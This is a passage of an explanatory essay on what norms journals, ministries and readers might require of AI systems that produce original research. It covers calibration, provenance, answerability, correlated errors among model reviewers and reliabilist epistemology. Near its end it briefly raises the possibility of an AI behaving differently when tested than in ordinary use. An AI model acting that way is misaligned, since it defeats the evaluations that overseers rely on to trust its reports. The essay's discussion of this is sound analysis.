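# Norms and Practices for AI Systems That Produce Knowledge

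## What it means for an AI system to produce knowledge

An AI knowledge producer is an AI system that does original research or analysis rather than relaying what others have found. By late 2026 such systems had proved long-open conjectures, written hundreds of economics papers and forecast political events about as well as the best human forecasters. Some of this work reached the public before anyone had worked through it. Journals, newspapers and ministries therefore have to decide what to require of such work before using it.

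Lukas Finnveden distinguishes producing knowledge from communicating it in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), an essay on how AI might improve or damage the ways a society finds things out. Producers do "the sort of work that you wouldn't get to publish on Wikipedia", which bars original research, while communicators talk with people and answer their questions. An Anthropic model produced knowledge when it proved a conjecture open since 1979. A chatbot that explains the conjecture to a student is communicating. One model can do both in a single conversation, so the distinction applies to pieces of work rather than to models. It matters because readers who doubt a communicator can check the original source, but a producer's work has no earlier source to check.

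An AI system that only reads existing research can still produce knowledge, because producing knowledge does not require new data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson combined published research on fish oil with published research on a circulation disorder called Raynaud's syndrome, and drew from them a hypothesis that no existing paper contained.

Most current AI systems that produce knowledge are built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large collections of text, and often images and code, to generate human-like writing. A research agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that plans and carries out many research steps by itself, such as searching the literature, running code and writing the paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes these agents from assistants that work under close human direction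 and from "self-driving" laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments within a fixed domain. The idea is older than language models. King helped build Adam, a robot from the 2000s that represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated their probabilities. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

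### Three kinds of output

How much people can trust a result depends largely on how they could find out it was wrong. On that basis, the output of AI systems that produce knowledge falls into three kinds: claims a computer can check, claims that can be tested with data or experiments, and judgements that nobody can check soon.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of the first kind. The 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of a large table. Valiant conjectured that none exists for the permanent, a statement specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another within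 hours. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the bounds. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial, which is enough to prove the conjecture.

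Both proofs are written in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* compares this process, called formal verification, to checking a sum with a calculator. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, so no human needs to read the proof for that purpose. Anthropic's repository carried the line "No human mathematician has checked the proof", which NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted. However, Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement matches what the accompanying paper says in English.

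That gap is small, and people can close it. In December 2026 Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller region into itself. Claude's proof that the answer is no runs to 3,640 lines of Lean. Within days, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside audit by Go Check Yourself, had rebuilt the proof, run it through three separate checking programs, and expanded the definitions in the formal statement to confirm that they describe the famous problem and not an easier one.

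Data can check some claims in economics. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, in which research agents write empirical papers on economic policy that compete in a tournament against human-written ones. Each paper uses real data and code to estimate the effects of a policy. A sceptic can rerun the code, which will expose a wrong calculation or an invented number. Rerunning it won't show whether the places without the policy were a fair comparison for the places that had it, which economists can argue about for years. Checks against data therefore vary in how much they can settle. They do have one advantage, which King describes as the honesty of nature. Physical measurements may be noisy, but their errors are not deliberate attempts to mislead.

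Short-range forecasts belong here too, because events show whether they were right. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces the practice of scoring them to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed on fundamentals and began collecting predictions that could later be proved right or wrong. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, a test run by an institute Tetlock heads, the best human forecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

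The remaining kind is long-range forecasts and policy analysis, which customers already pay for. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in its sector might develop, and has worked for the British government. A ministry usually wants to know what a policy would cause, perhaps decades out, rather than whether an event will happen. Scott Alexander explains why this is difficult in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose a system forecasts that the economy will probably be weak if the Democrats win an election. That may be correct only because a weak economy helps them win, in which case a voter can't use the forecast to judge what their victory would do. Waiting for the result can't settle the causal question, since only one of the two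 outcomes will happen. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody yet knows how far skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to causal questions.

Finnveden gives some reasons to expect the gap between these kinds of work to last. Work on understanding the world, such as geopolitical strategy, tends to get poorer feedback than work on building technology. It is harder to model precisely, draws on messier evidence, and is more exposed to political bias.

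### Reliability, calibration, provenance and answerability

Four terms recur in arguments about such work, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all. Suppose a research agent reads a city's accounts and lists 100 road repairs that it concludes ran over budget. An auditor checks the list and finds that 95 of them did.

Reliability is the share of a system's claims of a given kind that are true, here 95%. The agent's reliability could be different for other kinds of claims, such as those about hospital contracts.

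Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims prove true. When a well-calibrated system makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true. If the agent had put 60% confidence on each of its 100 claims about road repairs, a reader would have expected 40 mistakes and found five. The agent would have been reliable but badly calibrated, because it was underconfident. If it had claimed 99% confidence, the reader would have expected one mistake and found five, which is a more dangerous error. A second agent that also puts 60% confidence on each of its 100 claims, and is right about 60 of them, is perfectly calibrated but unreliable. Its claims alone don't justify accusing a contractor, but an auditor could reasonably use its stated odds to decide where to look first.

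A single missed forecast is weak evidence about calibration because, as Alexander notes, events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and in November it did. But the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. How much that counts against them depends on whether one treats it as many separate errors or as one repeated error.

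Provenance is the record of which data, run, source or argument a claim came from. In the city's case, it would link each repair to a line in the accounts, and might show the auditor that all five mistakes came from one misread column. The paper on the invariant subspace problem includes such a record. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the paper traces the idea to an OpenAI draft on a weaker problem, dated 27 September, that Claude read on 5 November, and dates the finished proof to 14 November.

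Answerability means being the party that must defend a claim, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. If a contractor on the list objects, the agent can generate a defence or a correction, but nobody can sue it or dismiss it. The duty falls on the city, on the developer, or on no one. Even a person who is willing to answer for a claim may struggle to do so. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he did not fully grasp the mathematics, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Alpöge could vouch for the Lean check but would have had more difficulty defending the argument line by line.

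### Why norms made for people may not transfer

Nobody can master every subject, so everyone takes a good deal on trust from scientists, journalists and other specialists. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this trust has traditionally rested on character as well as competence, meaning that experts should be sincere and know the limits of their expertise. To keep experts that way, institutions rely on the fact that people have reputations to lose, work slowly enough for colleagues to keep up, and can be questioned about the work they did.

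These supports were always weaker than they looked. When Tetlock scored experts' predictions, they did about as well as random guessing, yet the experts had kept their reputations. The supports still help somewhat, though, and AI producers weaken each of them.

The most visible difference between AI systems and human researchers is pace. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* records that one analyst collected 651 papers from the Zurich project, all written without human guidance. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Peer review developed for authors who write a few papers a year. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to produce more work than people can verify, which would leave people dependent on other AI systems to check it.

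That would matter less if the checkers' mistakes were independent, but they largely aren't. Suppose n estimates have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors correlates at r. Their average is then worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured r on rough numerical estimates and found about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At 0.59, thirty models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.7. Even on the most favourable of the paper's four data sets, where the correlation between models was 0.37, thirty models are worth fewer than three. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and found 0.77 among older models from three companies. At a correlation of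 0.2, thirty people are worth more than four independent forecasters.

The same thing happens outside numerical estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on nearly every question. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges, which are models that grade other systems' work, were about as correlated across providers as within one. Overlapping training data is a likely cause. Much of this evidence comes from small or older models answering short questions, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest research agents. But a rule that requires two or three independent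 reviewers needs rethinking if the reviewers are models.

An AI system's developer has a commercial interest in its results and often decides which ones are made public. In August 2026 OpenAI published proofs for ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The omission doesn't affect the ten theorems, because a checked proof is correct however many other attempts failed, but it prevents anyone from working out how reliable the system is. Selective reporting does more harm with empirical claims. If an agent tests 100 useless policies at the usual 5% threshold, about five will seem to work, and a developer who publishes only those five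 will have published only false results. Human scientists also select their results, but they can rarely run a study 100 times.

Commercial pressure also affects how news of a result spreads. Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, rumours circulated that Anthropic had found a way to break the encryption that protects most online traffic. The actual finding concerned a little-used scheme, and exploiting it would require a quantum computer with more components than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the company had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

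AI producers are easier to examine than people in one respect. Finnveden observes that researchers can control what an AI system has and has not seen, and so can run repeatable experiments on how it reaches its conclusions. For example, they can give a thousand copies the same evidence with one fact changed and count how many change their answer, which is impossible with a human author. Norms for AI producers could therefore require kinds of testing that nobody would ask of a person.

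### Four views on what to require

Proposals for such norms start from four different views:

- A person must understand each result and answer for it before others rely on it.
- Proven reliability is enough: if a system's claims of some kind have nearly always turned out true, people may believe the next one, whether or not anybody understands how the system got there.
- Each claim must carry evidence that others can check, however good the record of the system that made it.
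- Results should be published freely and checked by many independent bodies, ideally ones with different political loyalties, which is roughly what Finnveden proposes.

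## The view that a person must understand and answer for each result

Holders of this view think that before anyone relies on a result from an AI system, someone should understand why it is true and someone should be answerable for it. A person can meet one requirement without the other. The head of a laboratory can answer for a statistical analysis that only a junior colleague understands, and a student can understand a proof without being obliged to correct it if it fails. The distinction matters because the case for requiring answerability is stronger than the case for requiring understanding.

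### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have argued for this view very publicly because AI systems have been solving some of their field's hardest problems. In June 2026 a working group of 16 academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The *Leiden Declaration* holds that when mathematicians use automated techniques in published research, responsibility for the correctness of the results stays "exclusively with the human authors", as does responsibility for citing earlier work. Because language models often reproduce other people's ideas without crediting them, it says authors should actively look for the sources of a result and state in the paper where they could not find them. It also holds that credit belongs only to people.

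The working group is firmer about people answering for a result than about their understanding it. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI-generated proof, but it does not ask journals to refuse every proof whose authors can't follow it. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), Michael Harris, a member of the group, still describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

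Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, based a letter on the view that a person must understand and answer for each result. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on 11 September as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Tao was not opposed to AI, and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). Three days before the letter, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper was 166 pages long and had little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

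The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it took new ideas. Other mathematicians then gave talks on the solution and simplified it, until a student could learn the ideas from a textbook. An AI system can now produce a solution without anyone learning the ideas behind it, so the number of solved problems no longer measures understanding. The medallists also fear that mass-produced solutions will break the process by which mathematicians pass ideas to one another. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further, arguing that human understanding was always the product of mathematical work and that theorems and proofs were its residue.

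People can gain understanding from working on a problem even when they fail to solve it. Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about the age of 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt failed, but it involved taking the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which go up by 6 each time. Having found this pattern alone, Gowers understood the topic much better when it came up at school. Gowers still objects to the letter because mathematicians differ in what they want. Some value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems mainly because they lead to understanding. The letter seems to imply that the first group's motives are wrong.

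The letter's argument is about what mathematics is for. It gives even mathematicians who share the medallists' aims no reason to doubt a theorem that a computer has checked. It has less force where people mainly want an answer rather than conceptual insight, as when an engineer asks whether a bridge will survive a flood.

### Why trust may need someone to hold responsible

A more general argument is based on trust between scientists. Large research teams often contain nobody who could vouch for the whole result, as Koskinen (2023) notes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. A biologist may accept a statistician's analysis without having the training to check it. Many philosophers of science think this is reasonable only because scientists trust each other, and they distinguish trust from reliance. A colleague who invents data betrays the team's trust, whereas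 a rope that snaps only fails the climber relying on it. Trust of this kind is only appropriate towards someone who can take responsibility, and scientific institutions support it with training, peer review and records that let others check the work later.

Instruments used to fit this view easily. A scientist who can't explain how a microscope works can trust the engineers who designed it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems don't fit, because their computations are so fast and complex that nobody, including their developers, can know everything that matters to how they reach a result. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the result, and a scientist who depends on the system as heavily as on a colleague has no person to trust.

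Koskinen illustrates the danger with image classifiers, which researchers have caused to label almost any scene as a toaster by adding a small printed patch. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but an equally serious, less obvious mistake could enter the results unnoticed.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a good account of why such science deserves trust, not that scientists should stop doing it. Koskinen also makes an exception that has become more important since 2023. If an AI system only suggests a hypothesis, and people then justify it without the system, the system's opacity does no harm. A proof in Lean comes close to this case, because it can justify the result independently of the model that found it, and people understand how the checking program works. Koskinen's argument therefore has little force against the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, but much more against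 a long-range forecast, where the model's own judgement may be most of the evidence.

### How reliable answers could erode understanding

Another worry is what happens to people who use systems that are nearly always right. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes two ways of holding a true belief. A person may have got it from a dependable source, which reliabilist philosophers accept as good grounds, or may understand the reasons for it, which Hila calls reflective knowledge. Transfinite numbers, which describe the sizes of infinite collections, are one example. Someone who believes in them because mathematicians have proved that they exist is right to do so, but Hila thinks only someone who understands the proof can justify the belief.

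Hila accepts that people must take most of their beliefs on trust, as long as specialists understand the reasons in their own field and can therefore notice and correct mistakes. A highly reliable language model weakens specialists' incentive to work through those reasons. If enough of them stop doing so, everyone will be relying on answers that nobody could correct.

Part of this argument is out of date. Hila assumed that language models only pass on what people have already worked out, but models have since proved theorems that no person had proved before. The worry about incentives does not depend on that assumption, and it gets stronger as the models improve. But it is a prediction about how specialists will behave, and some may use the time they save to understand more.

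Specialists might not notice that they understand less. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe several ways in which AI tools could mislead scientists about their own understanding:

- Scientists may believe they can explain something in more depth than they really can.
- They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
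- They may believe a tool has no point of view, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

Messeri and Crockett fear that a few methods and questions will crowd out the rest, leaving a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They don't expect better models to solve this, and think more human-like ones could make it worse, because the problem comes from people's mistaken beliefs about themselves.

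Their argument is a problem for anyone who wants authors to vouch for their own understanding. If scientists often overestimate how much they understand, an author's sincere assurance is weak evidence. An editor would need to test the author's understanding, perhaps by asking the author to explain the paper's main argument to another specialist without the AI system's help.

### What journals require before publication

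Journals' current authorship rules focus on answerability. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* states that authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author, and that people are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with its help. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) explains that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper and, since it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. COPE also tells authors to disclose how they used AI.

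These rules establish who must answer for a paper, but say little about what that person must do before signing it. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a condition to fill the gap. For a claim g, they write P(g) = 1 if a researcher presents it as scientifically justified, and V(g) = 1 if people have completed the checks that a claim of that kind needs. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. The condition is:

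P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

On this view, researchers may present a claim as justified only if people have checked it and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. This applies however much of the work an AI system did, so a claim that came entirely from a model can meet the condition, while an unchecked claim fails it even if a person did all the work. Meeting the condition is not enough to justify a claim, since the checks may show that it is wrong.

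Stoyanov and Ilieva also require the responsible person to understand the essential evidence and reasoning and be ready to defend them, but they don't require the person to be able to reproduce every technical step. To make this practical, they want AI systems to record their main steps as they work, so that a researcher can follow them in order and ask for more detail about any that look doubtful. They accept that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. This hardly matters for a proof, because a reader can check whether each step follows, but it matters more for an analysis of messy data, where the record might leave out twenty earlier analyses that gave a different result.

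An economist who spent one working day reading each of the 651 papers from the Zurich project would need about two and a half years to reach even this limited understanding of them all.

### Objections to requiring understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that scientists already depend on results they don't understand. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees using formally verified AI proofs as another step in the same direction.

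Koskinen and Hila both reply that people divide up the work of understanding. No one mathematician has mastered the whole classification, but different mathematicians worked through different parts and could answer questions about them. Koskinen also considers the objection that human minds are as opaque as computers. That may be so, but scientists don't accept a colleague's hunch as a justification and instead ask for one that others can examine.

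This is a good reply when the AI output is an unexplained forecast, but a poor one when it is a Lean proof, which others can examine even if nobody has yet. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret such proofs afterwards, so the remaining dispute is whether others may use the theorem in the meantime. If a computer has checked the proof, and people have checked that the formal statement means what it should, waiting would protect those users from very little.

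A second problem is that people can sign work without taking the care a signature implies. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced three proofs related to the Navier–Stokes problem, from a collaboration with Levent Alpöge that used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint quoted Buckmaster's apology for the papers, one of which "can only be described as AI slop". Buckmaster said outside pressure had left too little time to make them readable. The authors had signed the papers and Buckmaster had publicly answered for their faults, but readers still lacked a clear explanation of the proofs.

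Stoyanov and Ilieva would reply that a name on a paper is not enough without real control over the work. Buckmaster's candour warned readers what to expect, which shows that answerability can do some good. But even if a rule requires authors to understand their results, they will still have strong reasons to publish quickly. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but criticises them for not using their letter to push for changes in how universities reward people, when postdocs have long depended on the length of their publication lists.

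A strict rule could also stop people from using true results. David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is ten billion lines long. A machine might find and check it, but nobody could read it in a lifetime. Bachman criticises the Leiden group for not saying whether mathematicians should reject such a proof. The hypothesis was still open at the time, but a proof came in November. Alpöge announced it without fully grasping the mathematics, and should have waited on a strict reading of Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition.

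The Leiden group asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". A delay would do little harm for most theorems, but it could do a lot if the result were a warning. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a river will flood on Friday, and the town's hydrologists need until Monday to understand why. Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition covers only claims that someone presents as justified, so the hydrologists could publish the forecast at once and label it as unchecked. Residents would then need another basis for deciding whether to leave, such as the system's record on earlier floods.

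### Two alternatives to ordinary authorship

Current rules can leave a useful paper with no eligible author. If a scholar prompts a language model and it writes a good paper, journals won't accept the model as the author, and the scholar may have contributed too little to qualify. Ryan's *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* (2026) proposes a new type of article for such cases, the Research-Discovery Report. The scholar would be the author of a report on what the AI system found, and would not claim to have done the research. The report would include the prompts, name the models and explain how the scholar used them. The scholar would check whatever is easy to check, such as the references, and respond to reviewers. Ryan expects scholars to be careful because bad reports would damage their reputations.

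Such reports would state accurately who did the work, and someone would be answerable for the description of it. They would be weaker on the parts of an argument that are hard to check, which the scholar might not have examined. Stoyanov and Ilieva consider it unethical for authors to leave their own checking to reviewers. A journal that published these reports would need reviewers with plenty of time, or would have to accept only reports of results that a computer can check.

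Jonathan Symons and a co-author address a different problem, how readers can know who contributed what. They argue that neither banning AI nor extending the definition of plagiarism to cover AI output would be enough. According to *How should norms of academic writing and publishing be changed*, a summary of their paper, sufficiently advanced AI systems should eventually "sign off" on statements of what the people and the AI each contributed. This would give readers better information about where the work came from if the systems report truthfully, but it would not make the systems answerable for it.

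Symons and a co-author worry most that their proposal would gradually shift power from people to AI systems and the companies that develop them. They reply that the real threat to human researchers comes from AI that can do better research, whatever the publishing norms. This is only partly reassuring, because if journals required an AI system's signature, its developer would gain some control over what people could publish, which it would not get just by selling a better research tool.

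Human work would still lose credit even if papers stated more clearly who did what. Bachman points out that mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, not the earlier results those depend on. As AI-generated theorems accumulate, more human work will lie two or three steps behind new papers, which will not cite it even if every AI system cites its sources perfectly.

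## The view that proven reliability is enough

People who hold this view would let residents act on a flood forecast that nobody yet understands, provided the system's earlier flood forecasts nearly always came true. They would judge an AI system's other claims the same way, by how often claims of that kind have proved right. The idea comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that philosophers developed for human perception and memory before anyone applied it to AI.

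### Reliabilism

Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He observed that the processes that produce unjustified beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to the truth. Justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the distance, because close looks are wrong less often. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability and did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

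On this view, a person can be justified in believing something without being able to give reasons for it. For example, someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing it. This makes the view attractive to people who want to use AI results they can't explain.

Reasoning needs a slightly different test, because even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman therefore asks whether the reasoning mostly yields true conclusions when its premises are true, and he also requires that the premises be justified. By this test, a research agent that analyses a data set flawlessly still doesn't give its users a justified conclusion if the data came from an unreliable source.

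Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's own nervous system, and was not thinking of machines. One of Goldman's examples even seems to count against relying on AI. Goldman thought that if someone believed whatever the Pope said, we would not call the resulting beliefs justified, even if the Pope were infallible. A person who believes whatever a particular AI system says follows much the same rule, so a reliabilist needs to explain why the two cases differ.

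### Reliabilism for computers

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer an explanation. They adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could inspect. In their version, called computational reliabilism, a person S is justified in believing a result p at time t if the belief results from m, where m is a reliable computer simulation. Nobody has to follow the steps. But Durán and Formanek add a demand that Goldman did not make: researchers who call a method reliable must give reasons for thinking so. The Pope's follower has no such reasons. Researchers can find them in four places:

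- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models in different ways and see whether they give the same result.
- **Past successes and failures** of the techniques that went into the program.
- **Expert knowledge** of which assumptions are sound and what range of results is plausible.

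Durán and Formanek trust verification and validation more than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. But in climate science, data for validation are scarce, so researchers have to rely more on experts. Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both predicted peaks at nearly the same times, although the regional model estimated that 5% to 10% more people would be affected. Because the models were so different, their agreement on timing is good evidence that the timing is right. Agreement between two language models is usually weaker evidence, because their errors are correlated.

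Durán later extended the theory to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, sound scientific concepts and methods, and testing by other people through debate and replication. High accuracy is only part of the first group, and Durán argues that it is not enough, using a notorious case. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a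 criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for such a belief.

This verdict is awkward for anyone who thinks that proven reliability is enough. If the network could sort strangers that well, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its output even without a theory of crime. But nobody had shown that it could, which gives a strict reliabilist a better reason to reject the output. Durán wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos.

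### Learning from a speaker who does not believe

In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people learn from a speaker's words rather than by coming to share the speaker's beliefs. As Zimmerman's review of the book (2008) puts it, a speaker has to be reliable as a speaker, not as a believer. If learning did require shared belief, as it is natural to think, nobody could learn anything from an AI system without first settling whether it has beliefs. Philosophy Now's review of the book describes the case of Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella does not believe in evolution, but she keeps her religious views out of the classroom and teaches that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that Stella's pupils come to know this even though Stella herself does not know it.

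If Lackey is right, readers can learn from an AI system whose statements are reliable, whether or not it believes them. Testers can then concentrate on what the system says without settling whether it has beliefs.

Critics of the example point out that the biologists whose findings Stella passes on already knew that humans evolved. A chatbot explaining a textbook also passes on what people already knew, but an AI system can produce a result that no person has worked out. Lackey's example can't show by itself that people can gain knowledge from such a result. To show that, a reliabilist needs Goldman's claim that a reliable process is enough.

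Stella's pupils also depend on her teaching the same lesson whether or not a school inspector is in the room. Similarly, an AI system's test results are good evidence about its ordinary work only if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists rely on thermometers and on colleagues without checking every reading or claim. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that neither kind of trust carries over to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks and underlies most current AI.

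Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas always sets off an electric charge under the right conditions. Galileo could improve telescopes without knowing the optics that made them work, because the lenses behaved consistently. Neither a trained network nor a simulation has such a direct physical link to the thing it describes, but people chose the simulation's equations and know when they apply. A trained network's rules come from training, and Duede sees no good evidence that people can recover them in a form they could assess.

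Trust in experts depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem without following the proof, because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and others have reviewed the proof. This works only if someone in the chain has examined the proof itself. Duede argues that if a neural network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them.

Duede does not think a good test record is enough either. Models that score equally well on a test can behave very differently in use. In fields where extreme events are fairly common, even a large test may leave out the ones that matter. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds, which would include experiments on the models themselves.

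Duede was writing about networks that make predictions and classifications. Duede's argument, like Koskinen's, applies less strongly to a research agent's proofs and code, which other people can examine, than to an unexplained forecast.

### Which track record counts

Every claim belongs to many classes, and a system may be reliable in some of them and unreliable in others. Philosophers call this the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of a person who believes they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be described as vision, vision in good conditions, or vision in good conditions at that place and time. Goldman saw in 1979 that a process defined so narrowly that it happens only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Olsson reports in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*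 that the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman consider reliabilism badly incomplete without a rule for choosing the class.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a research agent has made 1,000 claims about economics, and outside economists have found that 950 are true:

| Class of claims | Tested | True | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All economics | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Wages | 800 | 784 | 98% |
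| Trade | 200 | 166 | 83% |
| Trade in countries with poor statistics | 10 | 4 | 40% |

A new claim about trade in a country with poor statistics belongs to three of these classes. The last row is the most relevant, but it covers only ten cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A developer selling a product has an incentive to quote 95% instead.

Reliabilists can reply that people handle this problem fairly well in everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, in situations linked to the present one, from global reliability across many uses. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular claim usually needs local reliability. A sensible rule would be to define the classes before seeing the results, by features readers can recognise in advance, and then choose the narrowest class with enough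 cases. Here a reader might start from 83% and treat the last row as a warning.

That rule doesn't cover questions unlike any the system has faced before. For such cases, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recommends suspending trust without giving up on the system. A facial recognition program may have an excellent record on uncovered faces, but that record stopped applying to people who wore masks during the pandemic. Under this advice, users should wait until the masks come off or someone has made the program work on masked faces. This is good advice when people can see that conditions have changed, but they may not notice that a research question differs in an important way from earlier ones. The advice also means that a track record gives the least support to the most original results, which are often the ones people most want to use.

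### Whether a new version inherits the record

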